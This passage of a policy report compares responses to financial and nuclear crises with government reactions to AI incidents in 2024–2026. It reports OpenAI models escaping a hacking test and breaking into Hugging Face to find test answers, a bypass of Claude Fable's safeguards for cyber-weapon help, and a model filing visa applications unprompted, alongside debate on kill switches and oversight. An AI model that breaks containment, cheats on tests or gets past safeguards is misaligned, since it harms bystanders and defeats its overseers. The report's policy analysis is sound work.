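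*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes that pattern. It examines seven major US financial laws passed between 1913 and 2020 and finds that close elections and a bank merger, as well as crises, prompted major legislation. It also finds that proposals rarely pass without substantial changes, which qualifies Kingdon's point about the advantage of having a proposal ready. For example, in 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed a consumer-finance regulator run by a commission. Dodd-Frank created the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but put a single director in charge, whom the president could not freely dismiss. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2020, partly because the arrangement had so little precedent. A new AI agency with an unusual structure might face a similar challenge.

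The law professor John Coffee accepts that financial reform tends to follow crashes and that the resulting laws often have flaws, but he draws the opposite conclusion from Romano. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee 2012), he starts from the economist Mancur Olson's theory of collective action. Banks usually win because they are few, have a great deal at stake and can pay for lobbyists, while millions of investors each have only a little at stake and find it hard to organise. A crisis makes enough people angry that a politician can gain by organising them, and reform becomes possible for a while. If legislators always waited for calm, the industry would usually block reform.

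Coffee adds that the industry regains its advantage once attention fades. Regulators write weaker rules, enforcement slackens and Congress starts to repeal parts of the law, a cycle he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". On this view, the typical failure after a crisis is under-reaction, as a law that looked strong when it passed is gradually weakened.

Dodd-Frank fits the second half of the cycle quite well. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, points out that regulators published elaborate drafts of the law's planned limits on bankers' incentive pay but never adopted them. Dodd-Frank also applied stricter supervision to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and in 2018 Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion. Coffee thought $50 billion was probably too low and $250 billion possibly too high. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion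 in assets, failed after a run by its depositors. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also said that looser rules and weaker supervision after the 2018 law had contributed.

Others thought the act too weak from the start. *Regulating in the Light* (Taub, 2015) noted that the largest banks had grown since the crisis and could still borrow too much relative to their assets. *Dodd-Frank* (2013) describes the act as more an intricate reaction to the last crisis than a repair of the basic flaws in US regulation of Wall Street.

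If Coffee is right, the sunset clause, Romano's favourite remedy, has a serious drawback. It helps whoever gains from the law's expiry, which in the PATRIOT Act meant people who wanted to limit surveillance. In a law that regulates an industry, it would give lobbyists a fixed date on which they could end the law just by stopping Congress from renewing it, probably long after the public had lost interest. A compulsory review that leaves the law in force avoids this, though legislators may ignore its findings.

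AI seems to fit Coffee's theory, because a few developers would bear most of the cost of strict rules on frontier models while the benefit would be spread across the public. But the erosion he describes isn't inevitable, since he found much less of it in Europe, which had reformed more slowly. He suggested that lobbyists find the European Union harder to capture because no single party or election controls it.

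Dodd-Frank also shows that a law passed after a disaster can include unrelated measures. Section 1502 makes public companies investigate and disclose whether certain minerals in their products, such as tin and gold, come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours. Its supporters wanted to cut off money to armed groups, and senators had proposed a similar bill in 2009. The SEC estimated that companies would initially spend $3 billion to $4 billion to comply.

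The rule also did poorly against its own goals. *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (2017), by the economists Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim, found that armed groups looted and attacked civilians more often in the mining areas the rule affected. Parker and Vadheim suggested that groups which lost income from taxing mines turned to robbery. The Congolese government had also suspended mining in the area for several months, which makes the rule's effect harder to isolate. In 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the rule had not improved security in the region.

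The sponsors wanted the measure before Dodd-Frank, and a large bill that was likely to pass gave them a way to enact it, so panic had little to do with it. Legislators could add similar provisions to a major AI bill, on subjects such as copyright or children's use of chatbots. Some of these might be good policy, but Congress would give them less attention than they needed.

Using the financial cases as precedents assumes that there is time to respond. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, note that Congress passed Dodd-Frank after unemployment had peaked, and argue that a reaction to misaligned AI might come too late to help. This is a strong objection to waiting for an irreversible catastrophe, but it matters less after a warning shot, which by definition leaves time to act.

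### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but little radiation escaped. Birkland found that the accident produced little concrete change in Congress. The larger response came from the regulator and the industry.

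President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, and it reported seven months after the accident. It concluded that the main problems were with people and organisations more than equipment. Operators were poorly trained and worked in confusing control rooms, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had concentrated on large equipment failures and given too little attention to smaller ones that human error could make worse. The kind of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and operators there had made a similar mistake. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had warned colleagues, but nobody passed clear instructions to the operators at Three Mile Island.

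The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Three Mile Island action plan in May 1980. The plan covered operator training, control-room design, emergency planning and the sharing of operating experience, and much of it addressed causes that investigators had identified. The commission could act without a major new statute because it already licensed every reactor. No federal agency has had equivalent statutory power over AI models, which limits the comparison.

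The nuclear industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979. INPO sends experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant, then grades it. Chief executives see how their plants compare with others, and a poor grade can raise a company's insurance costs. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained that each company had a reason to put pressure on the worst-run plants, because a serious accident at one could turn the public against the whole industry.

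AI developers may share that fear, since one company's disaster could bring strict rules for all of them. But they compete for the same customers and guard their methods, whereas most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies that lost little by sharing theirs. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential, so it faces the same trade-off as aviation's voluntary reporting system.

Reactor orders in the United States had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident, so the timing does not support the common view that the accident, or the regulation that followed, ended nuclear construction by itself. Utilities ordered more than 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, the year before the accident, and they later cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected, and borrowing had become expensive.

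Construction costs were also rising before the accident. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) reports that costs rose by more than 20 per cent a year after inflation among American reactors that utilities began building from 1967 and finished before the accident. Those still under construction in March 1979 generally cost far more and took longer. New safety requirements probably contributed, since changing a half-built reactor is expensive, but these plants also suffered from high interest rates, poor management and weak demand.

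Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* that indirect expenses, such as engineering and the supervision of workers, accounted for more than half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, which holds in radiation after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that rise. Some of the extra engineering and supervision may also have come from regulation, but the findings make it hard to attribute the whole increase to a panicked response to Three Mile Island in 1979.

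Existing plants ran much better after the accident. American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s. Emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. INPO and better training probably deserve some of the credit, but most of the rise in output came in the 1990s, when many states opened their electricity markets to competition. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that competition and the sale of plants to specialist companies had raised operating performance by about 10 per cent. The rules adopted after the accident at least did not prevent reactors from running reliably.

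### Why responses differ

*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan. The contributors found that some crises led to major new laws, others to a reorganised agency or a few technical changes, and some to very little. The severity of the damage was a poor predictor of the response.

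The book gives more weight to how people explained the event. People demand different changes when the public blames one reckless company than when the crisis seems to reveal problems across a whole industry. Interest groups, officials and experts compete to supply the explanation, and the one that prevails affects which remedies look relevant. Existing institutions also matter, as they did in Chatham House's comparison.

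Three Mile Island fits this account well, because investigators established a convincing explanation before the regulator finished its plan, and the regulator already had the power to carry it out. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act nearly three years before the 9/11 Commission published its full report on the attacks. The commission put much of the blame on agencies' failure to share what they knew. The act had removed some legal barriers to sharing, but it had also granted many powers that had little to do with that failure.

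*Policy Shock* recommends that governments prepare for crises by setting up expert investigation bodies beforehand and planning to revise rules as evidence arrives. An investigation body can start work after any kind of disaster, whereas anyone drafting a bill in advance has to guess what the next one will be. The body still needs a legislature willing to wait for its findings, unlike Congress in 2001.

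## What governments have done after AI incidents so far

No AI incident has yet done damage on the scale of the 9/11 attacks or the 2008 financial crisis, so nobody has seen how a legislature would respond to one. But governments have responded to several smaller incidents since 2024, and their responses give some evidence on whether governments tend to do too much or too little.

| Trigger | Response | Delay | Legal instrument |
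|---|---|---|---|
| Robocall imitating President Biden, January 2024 | Callers need consent to use AI-generated voices | 18 days | Regulator's ruling under a 1991 act |
| Sexual deepfakes of schoolgirls and celebrities, from October 2023 | US law against publishing such images (TAKE IT DOWN Act) | 19 months | Federal statute |
| Sexualised images made with Grok, around the start of 2026 | EU ban on "nudification" apps | About 11 months until the ban applied | Amendment to the EU's AI Act |
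| Teenagers' deaths linked to chatbots, from February 2024 | Safety duties for companion chatbots in California (SB 243) | 20 months | State statute |
| Bypass of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Order that took two models offline worldwide | Not public, but the models were offline within hours of the order | Export-control letter |
| Break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, July 2026 | Two House bills, then a voluntary accord | Two days for the bills, ten weeks for the accord | Nothing binding by early December |

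### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI-generated copy of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, announced that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers therefore generally need a person's consent before calling them with an AI-generated voice. The FCC could move quickly because it already had a statute to interpret and had opened an inquiry into AI calls two months before the incident.

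The ruling is narrow, and the FCC can revise it without going back to Congress. But it is only loosely tied to the cause of the harm, which was deceiving voters. The ruling would not cover the same recording posted on social media. The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, $6 million under a separate ban on falsifying caller ID. So the ruling did little to punish him, though it closed off a possible defence for future callers.

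### Sexual deepfakes

In October 2023, teenage girls in Texas and New Jersey learned that classmates had used AI to make fake nude pictures of them. Similar pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X in January 2024. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request.

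The criminal provision fits the harm well. The removal rule also addresses a real problem, since Cruz said Snapchat had left pictures of one of the Texan girls online for months. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that platforms would delete lawful images because they had no time to check each request. The act sets no penalty for false requests and gives the person who posted an image no right of appeal. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years against this kind of abuse, welcomed the criminal provision but also objected to the removal rule, so the objection is hard to dismiss as platforms protecting their own interests. The Federal Trade Commission can easily check whether platforms meet the 48-hour deadline, but Congress did not require a review of how many lawful images they delete.

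After users of the Grok chatbot made large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children around the start of 2026, the EU added a ban on "nudification" apps to its AI Act. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It acts closer to the source of the images than a removal rule does, but regulators will find it hard to enforce against an anonymous website abroad. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the same amendment postponed the act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. European legislators tightened the law on a highly visible harm while delaying broader protections.

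Congress does not pass every bill, even on deepfakes. On 30 September 2026, Ted Cruz blocked a bill from Marsha Blackburn that would have let people sue over deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

### Chatbots and teenagers

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after long exchanges with ChatGPT. Both families sued the companies, and in October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243.

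SB 243 makes operators of companion chatbots publish and follow a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. This addresses a failure the families alleged. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must also suggest a break every three hours. That seems a weak response to a child's dependence on a chatbot, and a company can avoid the requirement by not finding out how old its users are. Injured users can sue, which helps with enforcement, and from 2027 operators must send the state yearly reports that legislators could use to revise the law.

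On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for children if they could foreseeably encourage self-harm or pose certain other dangers. He said the bill might amount to a complete ban for minors. That was a reasonable concern, because developers cannot guarantee what a language model will say in every conversation. Supporters could answer that a product without such a guarantee is unsuitable for children. The legislature was willing to go much further than Newsom, so California's moderate outcome depended partly on his veto.

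### The order against Claude Mythos and Fable

The June 2026 export-control order is the strongest example of a drastic response, and nobody had reported any serious harm when officials issued it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. They returned on 1 July.

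Export-control rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The department can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein thought the legal theory plausible but doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing rules did not cover it.

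The two sides disagreed about what led to the order. David Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and get help with a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. If Anthropic was right, the order did little to improve security, because similar models stayed online.

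The order does badly on breadth whichever account is true, because it cut off American users to reach foreign ones. Officials reversed it, but they had published no standard that Anthropic could meet to restore access to its models. The order does very well on enforcement, which is partly why such a power is worrying.

In the same month, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as de facto licensing, meaning that the government controls releases in practice although no statute requires a licence. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Companies have good reason to comply with such requests after seeing officials take a competitor's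 products offline after it refused one.

In October the administration still had not published the framework. Conner notes that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could share those models with other governments. Legislators who want to correct the system therefore face the same secrecy they faced with the PATRIOT Act's telephone programme.

### The Hugging Face incident and two bills

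The OpenAI models that escaped in July were taking a test of their hacking ability, with some safeguards turned down. They broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call this the first publicly verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved party's systems entirely on their own. Hugging Face stopped the attack by 13 July, but OpenAI didn't find evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July and disclosed the incident on 21 July.

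The next day, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. On 23 July, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, developed over seven weeks from a public draft. The table relies on an account of the first bill from Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), and on the July version of the second, *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

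| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from models that cost over $100 million in computing | Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for large companies |
| Duties before an incident | Keep the ability to restrict, suspend or shut down a model | Large developers publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit |
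| Duties after an incident | Report certain incidents and preserve records, including the model itself | Report within 72 hours, even if a loss of control caused no harm |
| Power to stop a model | Homeland Security, with milder measures available | Commerce, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first |
| Largest civil penalty | $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order | $10 million per violation, with each day counting separately |

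The FRONTIER Act better addresses the cause of the incident, because it covers models that companies use only internally and requires developers to report escapes. But it doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer could dispute which escapes count. The Kill Switch Act would make companies preserve the records that investigators need, whereas the FRONTIER Act gives the government no power to demand documents. So the Kill Switch Act wasn't worse in every respect, even though it appeared overnight, and Lieu and Moran may have begun work on it before the incident.

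The FRONTIER Act requires yearly reviews of the rules for safety frameworks. It lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to change the law if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing.

### Whether a kill switch addresses the failure

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) argued that the Kill Switch Act was aimed at the wrong problem. OpenAI had described its models as so capable that they broke out, which also advertised them shortly before the company's planned public share sale. Klonick saw an ordinary corporate failure that a shutdown power would not fix, in which OpenAI weakened its own safeguards, built poor containment and exposed another company to harm. She wanted mandatory incident reports, independent audits and security standards for testing, and liability for harm to third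 parties. A poorly chosen law could also last, as websites' cookie notices have.

The timing supports this argument. Hugging Face had stopped the attack at least five days before OpenAI found evidence of the escape, so nobody at OpenAI would have known to use a kill switch. But Klonick is too quick to treat the bill as only a kill switch, since it also includes a reporting requirement.

Covino and colleagues, who research AI policy, agree with much of this agenda, and also want standard incident reports and oversight of models that companies use internally. But they disagree about the cause. They think the models' behaviour was part of the failure, because the models attacked a bystander to cheat on the test, and OpenAI had reportedly been warned that its training approach could lead to such incidents. On this view, better containment is necessary but not enough, because more capable models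 will find flaws that their developers missed. So they also recommend research on alignment and better tools for defenders.

Klonick's remedies would cover most of the problem if an ordinary, well-run test environment would have contained these models. Otherwise, governments also need rules on how companies train models and a way to stop a model that escapes. An investigator with access to OpenAI's records could probably determine whether such an environment would have worked, but Congress has not created such a role.

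### Congress from September to December

In early September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten humanity's existence. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill within a week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but also to override state AI laws.

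The momentum did not last. Trump called the warnings a "hoax", and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said companies could regulate themselves. No bill had enough support to advance, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Many Democrats and safety advocates disliked the FRONTIER Act because it would override state laws. The House was also about to leave for six weeks, until after the November elections (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled too (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

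That day Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill would have created an AI Safety Board to set binding standards, with access to new models at least 45 days before release. Cruz objected that it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, ignored conflicting state laws and was too hasty. The last objection had some merit, because the bill did not yet have a number. But the bill Cruz was helping to write was still not public in mid-September.

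Hours later, the White House released a voluntary accord with AI companies, which had promised internal controls and outside review. The accord set no deadlines, and the companies agreed to some only in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six signatories have until 31 December to hire an outside auditor and until 31 January to set minimum internal standards. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies' promises remain voluntary.

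The administration used stronger language after Anthropic reported in October that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government website. Within a day or so, the White House's AI task force declared that reporting and correcting such incidents was "not optional" for any AI company. But Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) noted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the task force specified no penalties. The demand addressed a real gap quickly, but it may do little to deter companies from hiding incidents.

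By early December, members of Congress had produced much more ambitious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, from Trahan, relies on independent organisations to test models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
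- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. This would turn de facto licensing into law.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before even internal use. It would make developers liable for unintended harm to others, and officials could limit how fast capabilities grow.

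The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the causes of the Hugging Face incident, since it covers internal testing and pays attention to the victim. Its limits on capability growth go well beyond that incident, so they need a separate justification. Hashim and colleagues favour the bill but complain that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. But a new agency would need some of that time to hire people who can test these models, and the Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The bill is still a discussion draft, and its sponsors outlined it only in November, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

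### Which incidents lead to laws

Officials have generally acted within days or weeks when they could use an existing power. Legislators have passed narrow laws where they could point to identifiable victims. Congress has passed no general law on frontier models. The narrow laws took longer than Sarbanes-Oxley, so they are not examples of legislators rushing to act in the first weeks of alarm.

Coffee's account of lobbying might explain the delay on frontier models, but ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the industry publicly asking for rules while Washington held back. Companies can support regulation in general and still resist particular bills, but in September the most prominent open opposition came from Trump and Johnson. Visibility probably matters too, since voters can easily imagine a classmate making a fake nude picture, while few people saw the damage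 from the Hugging Face break-in.

California, New York and Illinois are exceptions because they passed frontier-model laws without waiting for a disaster. Yet Covino and colleagues think the Hugging Face incident, the first major one, probably fell below those laws' reporting thresholds. The EU's rules for AI systems have a similar gap. According to LawAI, their definition of a serious incident appears to cover damage to physical property but not this kind of break-in, although the European Commission has issued guidance for AI models that tries to work around the problem. Because they acted early, these governments already have laws they can amend.

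Congress may still act. By early December, less than five months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, which is less time than Congress took to pass Sarbanes-Oxley. Democrats will take control of Congress in January, but Trump can veto their bills.
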